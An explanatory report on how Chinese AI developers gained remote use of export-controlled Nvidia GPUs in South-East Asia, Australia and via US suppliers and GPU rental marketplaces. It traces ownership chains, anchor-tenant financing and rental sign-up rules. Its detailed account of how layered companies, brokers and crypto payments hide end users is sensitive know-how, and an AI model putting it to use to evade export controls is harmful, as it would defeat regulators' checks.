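The first match is clear from the numbers, but the second takes a calculation. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, and Nvidia's specifications put a GB300 system with 72 GPUs at about 180 petaflops for 16-bit numbers (without sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the figure). Multiplying this by 249 gives exactly 44,820. Neither article links the entries, but the matches suggest that Megaspeed was buying these machines to fill Alibaba's orders. Each order would be roughly 18,000 GPUs, assuming the usual eight per H200 server.

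Apex's deposits also look large enough to have paid for hardware. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440, or about $3.45 million per system each time. The GB300 systems Speedmatrix ordered that July cost about $3.2 million each, or $3.8 million with the additional components listed alongside them. Culper Research, an investment firm that stood to gain if Nvidia's shares fell, had alleged in May that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's chip purchases through Apex. The size of the deposits supports at least that part of its account.

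The deposits are also relevant to whom the chips were "for" under the headquarters test. If Alibaba asked for particular machines and paid deposits close to their cost, the argument that they were for Alibaba is stronger, even if Megaspeed owned them and they never left Malaysia. But a customer that reserves a large cluster anywhere may have to pay in advance.

The records do not identify the end users, and Reuters could not determine which deals went ahead. Alibaba may not have been the end user of everything Apex rented. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in July 2026 that Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, had access to about 20,000 Nvidia chips under an agreement with Alibaba, one of its largest investors. Those chips may not be Megaspeed's, but the deal shows that a provider could trace a customer to Alibaba and still not know whose model was running.

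### What a check at each level would return

On the customer's side, Apex belongs to a Cayman company, which belongs to Alibaba Group Holding, possibly through further companies. On the provider's side, Speedmatrix belongs to Megaspeed, which belongs to Swiftdata. Liang names no owner above Swiftdata.

| Company checked | What the check would return | Any link to China? |
|---|---|---|
| Apex | A Singapore company formed in 2023, its address and its immediate shareholder | Yes, if someone looks up who leases the building |
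| Cayman company above Apex | Name, status and registered office | No |
| Alibaba Group Holding | A Cayman company whose public filings describe its business and offices | Yes |
| Speedmatrix | A Malaysian company, its parent and the assets it has pledged to Apex | Yes, for someone who knows who owns Apex |
| Megaspeed | A Singapore company, its former name, its director and its owner, Swiftdata | Yes, through the name 7Road |
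| Swiftdata | A Singapore company formed in 2023, with the same director as Megaspeed | No |

Apex's address and the pledge are better clues than the ownership entries, which are the least helpful here. The pledge is on file in Malaysia only because Apex wanted security for its money.

These layers are also unlikely to have hidden Alibaba from Megaspeed. A company less than two years old that puts down $2 billion must have a much larger backer, and Megaspeed would have wanted to know who that was before building data centres for the company. The layers probably did more to hide Alibaba from companies further up the supply chain, such as server makers and Nvidia, and from the public.

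### The investigations

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible export control violations, according to the Department of Justice. In May 2025, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean officials. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

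Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, ordered $804 million of systems from the server maker Aivres in July 2025, a month after Nvidia decided to ban sales to Megaspeed. If Aivres delivered the systems, the ban did not stop the subsidiary from buying through a server maker. Aivres has ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US put on the Entity List in 2023. Nvidia told Reuters that it was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it.

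US investigators have been looking into whether Megaspeed sent chips into China without a licence, one of two separate suspicions Bloomberg reported in December 2025, according to Crypto News Navigator. Officials had noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware. That discrepancy is a reason to ask where the other chips went, though they could have been in storage or at undisclosed sites. Nvidia has said repeatedly that it found no evidence of diversion or smuggling, according to Thairath Online.

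The other suspicion is that Megaspeed, though registered in Singapore, is in practice a Chinese company. If its real headquarters were in China, it would have needed licences to buy advanced chips wherever it put them. An October 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office, drawing on press reports, described near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore and executives who were mostly based in China. The chief executive at the time, a Singaporean citizen, lived in Shanghai. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* found two employees at the Singapore office on a weekday. This evidence is not conclusive, since a company that rents out servers needs few office staff, but it is a better guide to where the headquarters is than the company's registration.

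On 23 November 2026, BIS added seven companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and Apex. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), which quotes the rule, notes that BIS acted on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that any had occurred. The rule does not name Apex's parent. Bot Mutiny found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed. Since February 2025, Singapore has separately been investigating possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. Those declarations bear more directly on whether someone lied about a customer than the ownership records do, but the authorities have not published them.

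Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls, and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. Alibaba said Apex's listing was "erroneous" because Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and that it would challenge the decision. Alibaba's statement does not deny renting, and both of its claims about the listing could be true even if Apex rented every system in the contract records, as long as the machines stayed in South-East Asia.

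Much of the publicity in November 2026 concerned a personal relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and unproven reports that she had acted for Chinese intelligence. China denies that she did. Singapore says it did not investigate her for espionage, according to AsiaOne.

### Four tests of the same customer

Suppose a company registered in Singapore wants to rent 200 servers in Malaysia. It has three employees in Singapore, who handle contracts and payments. The 60 engineers who will use the servers work for its parent group in Shenzhen. A Cayman company owns all of the Singapore company's shares, and the group's listed parent, headquartered in Shenzhen, owns the Cayman company.

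| Test | Answer | What the provider needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Place of registration | Singapore | An entry in the company register |
| Location of staff | Singapore for the company's own employees, Shenzhen for the people using the servers | Payroll records and a list of users |
| The company's own headquarters | Singapore by its office, perhaps Shenzhen if managers there make the decisions | Evidence of who runs the company, and from where |
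| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Shenzhen | The full ownership chain |

The November 2026 rule combines the last two tests. Morrison Foerster says it covers significant computing power provided "to or for" companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. The customer in the example therefore counts as Chinese under the rule, wherever its own headquarters is.

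Now suppose the Shenzhen group sells the Singapore company to a Singaporean investor. The company is still registered in Singapore, and its ultimate parent is no longer Chinese. If managers in Shenzhen still run it, its headquarters may be there, but that is much harder to prove than ownership. This is roughly the dispute over Megaspeed. If the company is now independent but rents the servers for its former parent, neither its headquarters nor its ultimate parent would identify it as Chinese, so the provider would have to find out whom the computing power was for.

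### Companies that really moved, and mixed ownership

Some companies have moved their operations out of China, not just their registration. Two founders might close their Beijing office, move to Singapore with 40 engineers and raise most of their money from American funds, while a Chinese fund keeps 15 per cent. If the company's registration, staff and headquarters are all in Singapore and it has no Chinese parent, it is not a Chinese customer, even though its founders hold Chinese passports and its first product came out in Beijing. Reuters notes that setting up in Singapore to reduce exposure to US-China tensions is sometimes called "Singapore-washing". The term covers both this company and one that rents a desk in Singapore but keeps all its staff in Beijing.

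A partial move is harder to classify. If 25 of the 40 engineers stay in Beijing while the founders run the company from Singapore, most of the engineers are in China, but the company would probably count as headquartered in Singapore. The US test depends on where the company is headquartered, even though the engineers in Beijing would still be using the chips from China.

The headquarters test takes no account of where shareholders come from, so Alibaba counts as Chinese even though it has shareholders all over the world and for years the largest was SoftBank, a Japanese company. If a Malaysian company held 60 per cent of a joint venture and a Chinese group held 40 per cent, the ultimate parent would normally be Malaysian, but the Chinese group could still have a contractual right to most of the computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*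 (2026) requires data centres to check for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. The data centre would therefore have to look for the 40 per cent stake, although the stake alone would not make the joint venture a Chinese-headquartered company.

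## Neoclouds and brokers that assemble clusters for Chinese tenants

A subsidiary such as Apex can sign a contract for computing power abroad, but another company has to buy the machines. For large clusters, a neocloud or telecoms company usually orders the servers because a tenant has already promised to rent them. Sometimes a broker brings the parties together.

### How a deal comes together

Suppose an AI developer in Shanghai wants 2,000 GPUs for three years. It finds a company in Indonesia willing to own them and signs a contract to rent them all. Such contracts are often "take-or-pay", meaning the tenant owes the rent even if it leaves the machines idle. The GPU business calls a customer whose rent makes a whole project viable an "anchor tenant", a term borrowed from property developers.

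The Indonesian company can then use the contract to raise money. A US deal with no stated link to China illustrates the sums involved. QumulusAI (2026), a neocloud, agreed to lease 50 servers with Nvidia's B200 chips from a finance company for about $26 million over three years, with an option to buy them at the end. At eight GPUs per server, that is about $2.50 per GPU for each hour of the lease, before QumulusAI pays for electricity, a building or staff. If it found customers for only 60 per cent of those hours, it would have to charge over $4 an hour to cover the lease. A tenant that pays for every hour removes this risk, so a financier will lend more readily to a neocloud that has one.

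The tenant can also provide the money itself, as Apex seems to have done when it paid Megaspeed deposits close to the cost of the machines. A financier that relies on the tenant's rent will want to know who the tenant is and whether it can pay, so it is one of the few outsiders likely to know the tenant's identity. In a lease like QumulusAI's, the finance company also owns the servers, so the chips' legal owner may never operate them.

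Once the financing is arranged, the Indonesian company orders servers from a manufacturer, which buys the GPUs from Nvidia. The company then installs the servers in its own data centre or in rented space and gives the developer a login, which lets the engineers in Shanghai use the whole cluster remotely.

The manufacturer's records correctly name the Indonesian company as the buyer. Export paperwork mainly covers who will receive and operate the goods, and the Indonesian company does both. A form can therefore correctly list it as the end user of the servers even though the customer using their computing power is in Shanghai. Leaving out the tenant's name requires a lie only if someone asks who will rent the machines.

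One tenant often takes nearly all of a neocloud's capacity. A developer training a large model wants every GPU in the cluster. A young neocloud may also lack the sales staff and software to serve hundreds of small customers. Lenders can assess a single tenant with a strong balance sheet more easily than a forecast of demand from customers who have not signed up.

Brokers are the hardest participants to document. A broker knows which developer needs chips, which manufacturer can deliver them and which data centre has spare power, and earns a commission for connecting them. A deal may not need a separate broker, because the manufacturer also has a reason to find tenants, who create demand for its servers. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports that US prosecutors, in a criminal case about smuggling rather than cloud rental, described a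 "rotating cast" of brokers who allegedly helped divert Super Micro servers to China.

### INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta

In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal traced a cluster from a server maker in California to a data centre in Jakarta and a tenant in Shanghai. The tenant was INF Tech, a start-up that develops AI for finance and health care, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. The table shows the chain the Journal reported, based mostly on the account in PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell AI chips made their way to China*.

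| Company | Part in the deal | Ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sold the chips to Aivres | US company |
| Aivres | Sold 32 GB200 server racks to Indosat for about $100 million | Californian company. Inspur, the Chinese server maker on the Entity List, owns a third of its parent |
| Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison | Bought the racks after securing a tenant, and operates them | Indonesian telecoms company. Ooredoo of Qatar controls it, and CK Hutchison of Hong Kong has a smaller interest |
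| INF Tech | Rents the computing power | Shanghai start-up |

Despite PC Gamer's headline, the chips did not go to China. They are in Jakarta, and INF Tech uses them remotely.

A GB200 rack holds 72 GPUs, so 32 racks hold 2,304. This matches the roughly 2,300 that INF Tech could use, which suggests it rented everything Indosat had bought. The price works out at about $3.1 million per rack.

The cluster is large enough to train a substantial model. Each rack performs about 180 petaflops on 16-bit numbers, according to Nvidia's specifications. At 40 per cent of that speed, the 32 racks would carry out about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. That is close to outside estimates of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, though the developers of the leading models of 2026 need far more.

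Yet the site would draw well under the 10 megawatts at which BIS advises sellers to examine a data centre more closely. A GB200 rack draws about 120 kilowatts, so all 32 would need roughly 4 megawatts.

INF Tech also has ties to Fudan University in Shanghai, where its founder, Qi Yuan, has led an AI institute. University researchers might therefore use the cluster too, but his post there does not show that they do. Even with the right tenant on file, a provider like Indosat may not be able to tell whether the person logging in works for the company or for a partner.

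### Why the Jakarta deal appeared lawful

Lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal, according to Tom's Hardware. The advanced chip controls did not require a licence for Indonesia. Indosat passed the headquarters test because neither it nor its controlling shareholder is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. CK Hutchison's smaller interest in Indosat did not change this. Once the racks were in Jakarta, BIS did not regard renting them out as an export.

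The Biden administration's broader rule of January 2025 would have required a licence for Indonesia, but BIS dropped enforcement before companies had to comply. INF Tech said its business was finance and health care, which would not have alerted a supplier to any weapons or military intelligence work that could have required a licence.

The weak point is that Indosat bought the racks after it had found its tenant, INF Tech, which seems to have taken all of them. That makes it arguable whom the racks were "for" under the headquarters test. Indosat could say that it bought them for its own cloud business and would still own them if INF Tech left, while a regulator could reply that Indosat would not have ordered them without INF Tech. The same question arises in almost every deal with an anchor tenant.

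Indosat has a large telephone business and does not exist only to rent to Chinese developers. NVIDIA's *Indonesia on Track to Achieve Sovereign AI Goals* presents a centre the two companies are building with Blackwell chips as a way for Indonesians to create AI and not just use it. INF Tech's racks may be unrelated to that centre. But a provider can serve both a national programme and a Chinese tenant, so the "sovereign AI" label is a poor guide to who is using its chips. Indosat has since announced a target of 1 gigawatt, about 250 times what the 32 racks draw, according to *Indosat launches Zankore by Indosat to serve Asia-Pacific’s AI demand* (2026), a sponsored article in The Jakarta Post.

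### ByteDance's cluster in Malaysia

In March 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns TikTok, was planning a much larger cluster in Malaysia with Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian neocloud. It would have about 500 Blackwell systems containing roughly 36,000 B200 chips, and the hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion. Aolani would own and operate the cluster, and Aivres would again supply the servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*.

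At the time, Aolani had about $100 million of hardware. If it completed the order, machines for ByteDance would make up about 96 per cent of its hardware by value. An order worth 25 times its existing hardware would be too large to fund from its own savings, so the money would have to come from ByteDance, a lender or supplier credit. A lender or supplier would be relying on ByteDance's rent for repayment.

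The estimate is $5 million per system, compared with the $3.1 million Indosat paid per rack. The higher figure probably includes networking, storage and other equipment.

The November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12 million TPP. A GB200 rack has a TPP of about 2.9 million, so five racks exceed it. INF Tech's 32 racks have nearly eight times the threshold, and ByteDance's 500 would have about 120 times.

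Aolani and Nvidia knew that ByteDance was the tenant, and Nvidia told reporters that it had no objection to the deal. The export rules allowed the arrangement because Aolani owned the machines; ByteDance would have needed a US licence to buy Blackwell chips for itself in Malaysia. Aolani's ownership also kept ByteDance's name out of the purchase.

ByteDance planned to use the chips for AI research outside China and to meet growing demand from customers around the world, according to Reuters. Some of the work might therefore have involved no engineers or users in China, though ByteDance would still be a Chinese customer.

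These were plans as of March 2026, and it is unclear how many of the 500 systems Aolani installed before the rule changed in November. The Decoder reported that ByteDance was also in talks about capacity in Indonesia. Aolani said it complied fully with export rules. It continued to work with Nvidia, and in September YCO Cloud (2026) announced a project with both companies to install newer GB300 systems in the Philippines.

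### The accusation about Moonshot and Thailand

The US government has accused Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, of unlawfully using a cluster like these. On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and used them remotely in Thailand to train its new model, Kimi K3, according to *U.S. Accuses Moonshot AI of Using Restricted NVIDIA Chips, Stealing IP*. He also accused Moonshot of training on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, Quartz (2026) reported.

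Whether the arrangement was legal depends on how Moonshot "acquired" the servers. If Moonshot bought them, or a company in Thailand bought them on its behalf, whoever exported them would have needed a licence under the headquarters test. If a Thai provider bought them for its own cloud and rented time to Moonshot, the arrangement was generally lawful in July 2026. Remote use is consistent with either version, so an investigator would need the purchase order, the rental contract and the dates of both to tell them apart.

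No such documents are public, so the evidence is much thinner than in the Megaspeed case. Kratsios may have had intelligence that he could not publish, but the government was still investigating. Schwartz reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that a BIS spokesperson confirmed the agency was investigating whether Chinese firms such as Moonshot were getting access to advanced US chips. An administration official told Schwartz that discussions about adding Moonshot to the Entity List were preliminary.

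Moonshot made no widely reported reply to the claim about the servers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the United States should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. His argument does not establish what happened in Thailand.

Moonshot also reportedly had access to about 20,000 Nvidia chips through Alibaba. It could have trained Kimi K3 on those chips instead of, or alongside, servers in Thailand, and the two accounts could even describe some of the same machines. Separately, Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that US officials suspected a Bangkok company of helping to smuggle billions of dollars of servers to China, with Alibaba among the customers. Those servers allegedly left Thailand, whereas Kratsios said Moonshot was using servers located there.

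### Chinese-owned suppliers in California

In the cases so far, the Chinese company is the tenant. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, published on 25 November 2026, looked at Chinese ownership among companies that buy from Nvidia, specifically Aivres and RiCloud AI. C4ADS, a Washington research group, did the analysis for CBS, according to Deutscher's *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (2026). Some of the chips were later leased or sold to companies in South-East Asia, but the US government has accused neither Aivres nor RiCloud AI of wrongdoing, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026).

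Aivres used to be called Inspur, like its Chinese parent, according to *CBS Investigation* (Faisal, 2026). Deutscher calls Aivres a subsidiary of Inspur, but the Wall Street Journal reported that Inspur held a third of Aivres's parent company. Aivres itself is not on the Entity List.

Aivres is, however, a major supplier of the region's clusters. According to Asia Times, the New York Times found that Aivres had exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to South-East Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including over $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips, and that Chinese customers ultimately used the servers. Even if Aivres delivered all of the Jakarta racks and the two Megaspeed orders described earlier, they come to less than $1.5 billion, so much of the trade must have involved other orders.

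RiCloud AI is a newer company based in San Jose. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is headquartered in Shenzhen and listed in Hong Kong, according to Faisal. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after it was incorporated, and later rose to "preferred" cloud partner. Nvidia counts its sales to RiCloud as US sales. A sale in California to a Californian company is not an export, so the headquarters test would not have required a licence at that stage. The test could apply if RiCloud later sent the servers abroad for its own use.

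CBS highlighted a $120 million agreement under which RiCloud would lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese whisky importer that made a profit of $609,000 last year, according to Deutscher. The importer's own announcement describes the deal less firmly, as a non-binding letter of intent for about 300 units (Agencia Comercial Spirits, 2026). The deposit was $3.5 million, nearly six times the importer's annual profit, and the importer could normally recover it if the two sides did not sign a final lease.

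The accounts of RiCloud's parent, Yuxing InfoTech, also suggest that RiCloud had not yet bought the servers by the summer. Yuxing's main businesses are television set-top boxes, data-centre property, investments and leasing, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Its *2026 Interim Report* shows that the group had about HK$19 million ($2.4 million) in cash at the end of June and had spent only HK$180,000 ($23,000) on property, plant and equipment in six months. The segment that includes cloud computing had no revenue. The group would need outside finance to buy 300 of these servers, though RiCloud could have arranged it later.

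The importer seems serious about building a cluster. On the same day as the RiCloud letter, it signed another for a 50,000-square-metre data-centre site in Indonesia, according to *Agencia Comercial Spirits Eyes AI Expansion with $120M Nvidia Server Lease*. It later announced a construction contract worth $40 million to $50 million in West Java and a $10.1 million purchase of network equipment, as Webull's *CORRECTION* reports. If the plan went ahead, RiCloud would own or lease the servers, and the importer would supply the building and network. A whisky business has little need for 2,400 GPUs, so somebody else would presumably use the computing power, and that user would not appear in RiCloud's order.

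These announcements don't show that the user would be Chinese. A supplier's Chinese ownership is a reason to ask about its customers, but a Chinese-owned lessor can rent to a Malaysian bank, and ByteDance can rent from an American lessor.

### Nvidia's vetting of its partners

Nvidia mainly responds to such reports by saying that the rules allowed these clouds "by design", as it told Reuters about ByteDance, and that it vets its cloud partners.

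On the first point, Nvidia was broadly right until November 2026. But it was assuming that the provider bought the chips for itself. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's own condition was that the cluster had to comply with export controls when it was built. Whether a cluster that a provider orders for a single Chinese tenant meets that condition is open to dispute.

The claim about vetting is harder to assess because Nvidia does not publish the files, but the companies that passed give some indication of what the checks covered.

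| Partner | Standing with Nvidia | Link to China | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | Cloud partner from November 2023 | Split from a Chinese gaming company | Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and BIS put it on the Entity List in November 2026 |
| Aivres | "Elite", the top tier | Inspur | Nvidia was checking it in December 2026 and did not plan to sell to it |
| RiCloud AI | "Preferred" cloud partner | Parent in Shenzhen | No US accusation |
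| VSTECS | Owns four distributors that Nvidia lists as partners | Headquarters in Hong Kong, with a Chinese state-controlled shareholder | No accusation of export violations |

CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026) was a second investigation, into VSTECS. The company's state-controlled shareholder, Eternal Asia, has only a minority stake, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia partner VSTECS partly owned by Chinese state controlled company*. VSTECS's Hong Kong headquarters may matter more for export controls than that stake. Hong Kong counts as part of China, so an exporter would seem to need a licence to send advanced chips to a VSTECS subsidiary in Singapore or Thailand, whoever held the shares. It is not clear whether those subsidiaries handled advanced chips.

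These links were easy to find. Faisal (2026) points out in *Nvidia's Key Southeast Asia Partner Is Part-Owned by China, CBS Investigation Finds* that VSTECS described its ownership in its stock exchange filings. Yuxing is also a listed company, and Aivres used to carry Inspur's name. So either Nvidia did not check ownership closely, or it knew about these links and decided that they did not rule a partner out. The second explanation is quite plausible. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* reports that Nvidia lists more than 120 partners in China itself, so having a Chinese owner clearly did not prevent a company from becoming a partner in general.

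The Wire China also found that at least 23 of the Chinese partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations placed on the Entity List for military ties. Some of the tenders specified Nvidia chips, though the records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products. These bids are stronger evidence about the vetting than the partners' ownership is, because they show whom the partners were selling to.

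Aperia Cloud Services, an Nvidia partner in Singapore, bought Dell servers with H800 chips that Chinese government filings later linked to a Shanghai AI company, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Bloomberg did not say how the equipment had changed hands. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market, and exporters could send it to China without a licence until late 2023, so the date of any export would help show whether anyone broke the rules.

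Some checks eventually worked. Nvidia cut off Megaspeed more than a year before the government listed it, but only after the Commerce Department had asked for its sales records. According to Deutscher, 2CRSi, a server maker and Nvidia partner, received a grand jury subpoena about a client that it says it had already reported to the authorities.

Careful vetting of a partner would not necessarily identify its tenants. Nvidia could have checked Indosat's owners, finances and data centre, found nothing wrong, and learned nothing about INF Tech unless it asked who would rent the racks. Its response to the ByteDance deal indicates that, under the old rules, it could also have sold the chips knowing who the tenant was.

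After BIS announced the new rule, companies put an "unusually high" number of Nvidia GPUs up for sale, including thousands of B300s, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Deutscher. The chips were apparently meant for data centres that Chinese companies use. This suggests that many owners knew who their tenants would be, since owners with other tenants waiting would have had less reason to sell.

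## Peer-to-peer GPU marketplaces and blockchain-based networks

Peer-to-peer GPU marketplaces usually deal in much smaller amounts than the thousands of GPUs that INF Tech and ByteDance each arranged to use from a single provider. Many owners list machines on a marketplace, and strangers rent them, often for a few hours and a few dollars. Some marketplaces are ordinary web businesses that take credit cards. Others run on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and pay owners in a cryptocurrency token.

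Renters on these markets can stay nearly anonymous, which may appeal to Chinese customers who want to avoid attention, but most of the machines are a poor substitute for a cluster. The best-known case that reporters have linked to this kind of market was actually a large private deal.

### How a rental works on Vast.ai

Vast.ai runs an ordinary marketplace where owners, whom it calls hosts, install Linux and its software on a machine and list it for rent. A host can be anyone from a person with one gaming PC to a professional data centre. An automated test measures the machine's memory, network speed and processor performance and runs a short workload. A machine that does well enough can earn a "verified" label, which reflects the quality of the hardware, not who rents it.

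The host sets the price and how long the machine will stay available. Vast.ai ranks listings partly by how fast each machine runs AI software in a benchmark and how reliably it stays online. A renter searches by GPU model, price and location and accepts an offer, which fixes the rental's price and end date.

The renter's software then runs in a container, a sealed-off package that holds a program and everything it needs. Several renters can use the same machine at once, each with their own GPUs. Vast.ai charges them by the second from prepaid credit, takes a commission and passes the rest to the host. Renters can also bid for cheaper time, but a higher bidder can then pause their work.

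To rent on Vast.ai, a customer needs a working email address and at least $5 of credit, bought with a card or cryptocurrency. Hosts face stricter requirements and must verify their identity and sign a hosting agreement, according to Vast.ai's *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*. This makes commercial sense because a dishonest host could steal a customer's data or switch off a machine mid-job, while a renter who has paid in advance poses less financial risk.

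Vast.ai may hold more information about a renter than the sign-up requires. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025) lists names, postal addresses, telephone numbers and dates of birth among the details it may collect. The company also records each visitor's IP address, which identifies an internet connection, and can use it to estimate the visitor's location. Card numbers go straight to the payment company Stripe, so Stripe or the card's issuer may have better evidence of a renter's identity than Vast.ai does.

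The host knows less about the renter than either of them. Vast.ai has no established way for a host to message a renter, and hosts must keep renters' data isolated. A host may know only that someone is using its chips, whereas a neocloud at least has its direct customer's name on a contract.

The renter may not know who owns the machine either. In *Vast.ai*, a review for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Nishball and Patel describe renting a machine that the platform showed only as being in Czechia. They had to look up its IP address to guess which company was running it.

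### Renting through a blockchain

Akash Network replaces much of the platform's role with software on a blockchain. In the process described in Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, the renter posts an order describing the hardware they need and the most they will pay. Owners, whom Akash calls providers, then have about five minutes to bid. The renter accepts one of the bids, which creates a lease.

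The order, the bids and the lease are all on the public ledger. The renter sends the detailed instructions, such as which containers to start, directly to the provider, so they do not appear on the ledger. The containers usually start within a minute.

Before the lease begins, the renter puts a deposit into escrow, an account from which the network's software pays the provider automatically. The software makes a small payment each time the blockchain adds a block of records, about every six seconds. At 0.01 ACT per block, for example, a machine costs 6 ACT an hour, or about $6, because Akash ties the value of this credit to the dollar. If the renter closes the lease early, they get the rest of the deposit back. If the money runs out, the containers stop. No company has to invoice the renter or decide whether to let them pay later.

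A renter can buy ACT with a card through Akash's web console or convert Akash's own cryptocurrency into it. A renter who pays in cryptocurrency appears on the ledger as a wallet address with no name attached. But anyone can see which provider the wallet rented from, for how long and at what price, and the exchange that sold the cryptocurrency may know who the buyer is. The provider can also see the IP address the renter connects from, although it may belong to an intermediary.

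Providers publish details such as their location and hardware, and some have passed security audits, according to Akash Network's *Providers & Leases*. A renter can restrict an order to audited providers. Like Vast.ai's "verified" label, these audits protect renters but do not verify who they are.

### Who could turn a customer away

Aethir, founded in 2022, pays GPU owners in tokens but doesn't leave them to deal directly with renters. It began by renting idle GPUs to cloud gaming companies and then moved into AI. It offers business clients a service agreement, and its staff monitor the machines and set up new users. In *Aethir's Mark Rydon*, a CoinDesk interview with Aethir's co-founder, Reynolds (2025) reports that it also requires know-your-customer checks to verify participants' identities. The table compares Aethir with the other two.

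| | Vast.ai | Akash | Aethir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agrees the rental | Renter and host, through Vast.ai's platform | Renter and provider, through a lease on the blockchain | Business client and Aethir |
| What the renter provides | Working email address and a means of payment | Funded wallet, or a card payment through the web console | Identity details, at least for large deals |
| What the owner provides | Proof of identity and a signed hosting agreement | Public registration on the blockchain | Identity details, a wallet and named technical contacts |
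| Who could refuse the renter | Vast.ai | Each provider, though another may accept | Aethir |

The last row matters most for export controls. Vast.ai and Aethir are companies that a regulator can contact, and either could close a customer's account. An Akash provider can decline to bid or can end a lease, but the bidding software normally checks whether the provider has the right hardware, and a renter refused by one provider can go to another. The operator of Akash's web console could turn away customers who pay by card, but this would not stop anyone who uses the blockchain directly.

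Even a company that runs a marketplace may deny being a party to the rental. RunPod, another GPU platform, calls itself "only the venue to connect Hosts with consumers" in its terms but makes users declare that they comply with US sanctions and export controls, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' legal terms. SF Compute, which runs a market for GPU time, takes the customer's payment itself and provides its service only as US export rules permit. Such clauses give a platform grounds to remove a customer, but US export rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent GPUs before November 2026.

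Sanctions clauses also do not bar Chinese customers in general, though they are easy to mistake for a ban. Overclock Labs, the company behind Akash, has a programme for people who rent out gaming GPUs at home. Akash Network's *Terms of Service* (2026) for the programme require owners to give a name, an email address and a wallet address. The terms exclude people and organisations from Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria, parts of Ukraine and other places under US Treasury sanctions. The Treasury does not sanction China as a whole, so a Shanghai company could truthfully state that it is not from an excluded country, even though the chip rules cover China through Country Group D:5.

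Other token-based platforms vary in the information they collect. Clore.ai asks new users for an email address and password and accepts payment in Bitcoin, its own token or two dollar-linked cryptocurrencies, according to its *FAQ*. The 2024 version of io.net's *Privacy Policy* says the network may collect a user's name, postal address, telephone number and job title. A job title could help identify a renter's employer, but none of these details would show who owns that employer.

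### The Brisbane cluster

In late August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese AI developers were working with brokers to use Nvidia chips abroad. One broker, former bitcoin miner Derek Aw, persuaded investors in the United States and Dubai to help buy servers with H100 chips, according to Quartz's *Nvidia chips are banned in China*. In June 2024, his company installed more than 300 of the servers in a data centre in Brisbane, Australia, and three weeks later they were running AI work for a company in Beijing, as NDTV relayed.

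"There's a demand. There's a profit. Someone will supply it," Aw told the Journal, as quoted by Coinlive. He was also raising money for servers with Blackwell chips.

The Journal described buyers and brokers masking identities and payments with techniques from the cryptocurrency business. Quartz says some of the engineers used such methods to stay anonymous. Asia Economy's *China's AI Chip Import Blockade Solution* says brokers made transactions in Bitcoin to conceal identities. These accounts describe the trade in general and do not establish how Aw's client in Beijing paid or whether it used a false name. Lawyers told the Journal that the buyers, sellers and brokers were not breaking any laws.

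The story soon became associated with peer-to-peer markets. Zuhair's *Chinese Engineers Reportedly Accessing NVIDIA's High-End AI Chips* presented it as an example of "decentralized" GPU rental. That word describes a network of many independent owners, but Aw's company had used money from a few investors to put hundreds of servers in one data centre and was running them for a company in Beijing. This was a dedicated cluster with a broker, more like INF Tech's arrangement in Jakarta than an individual renting out a gaming PC.

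It was also large. At the usual eight GPUs per server, 300 servers hold 2,400 H100s, more than three times the size threshold in the November 2026 rule. The short gap between installation and use suggests that Aw had found the client before the servers arrived. If so, his purchase, like Indosat's, raises the question of whom the chips were "for" under the headquarters test.

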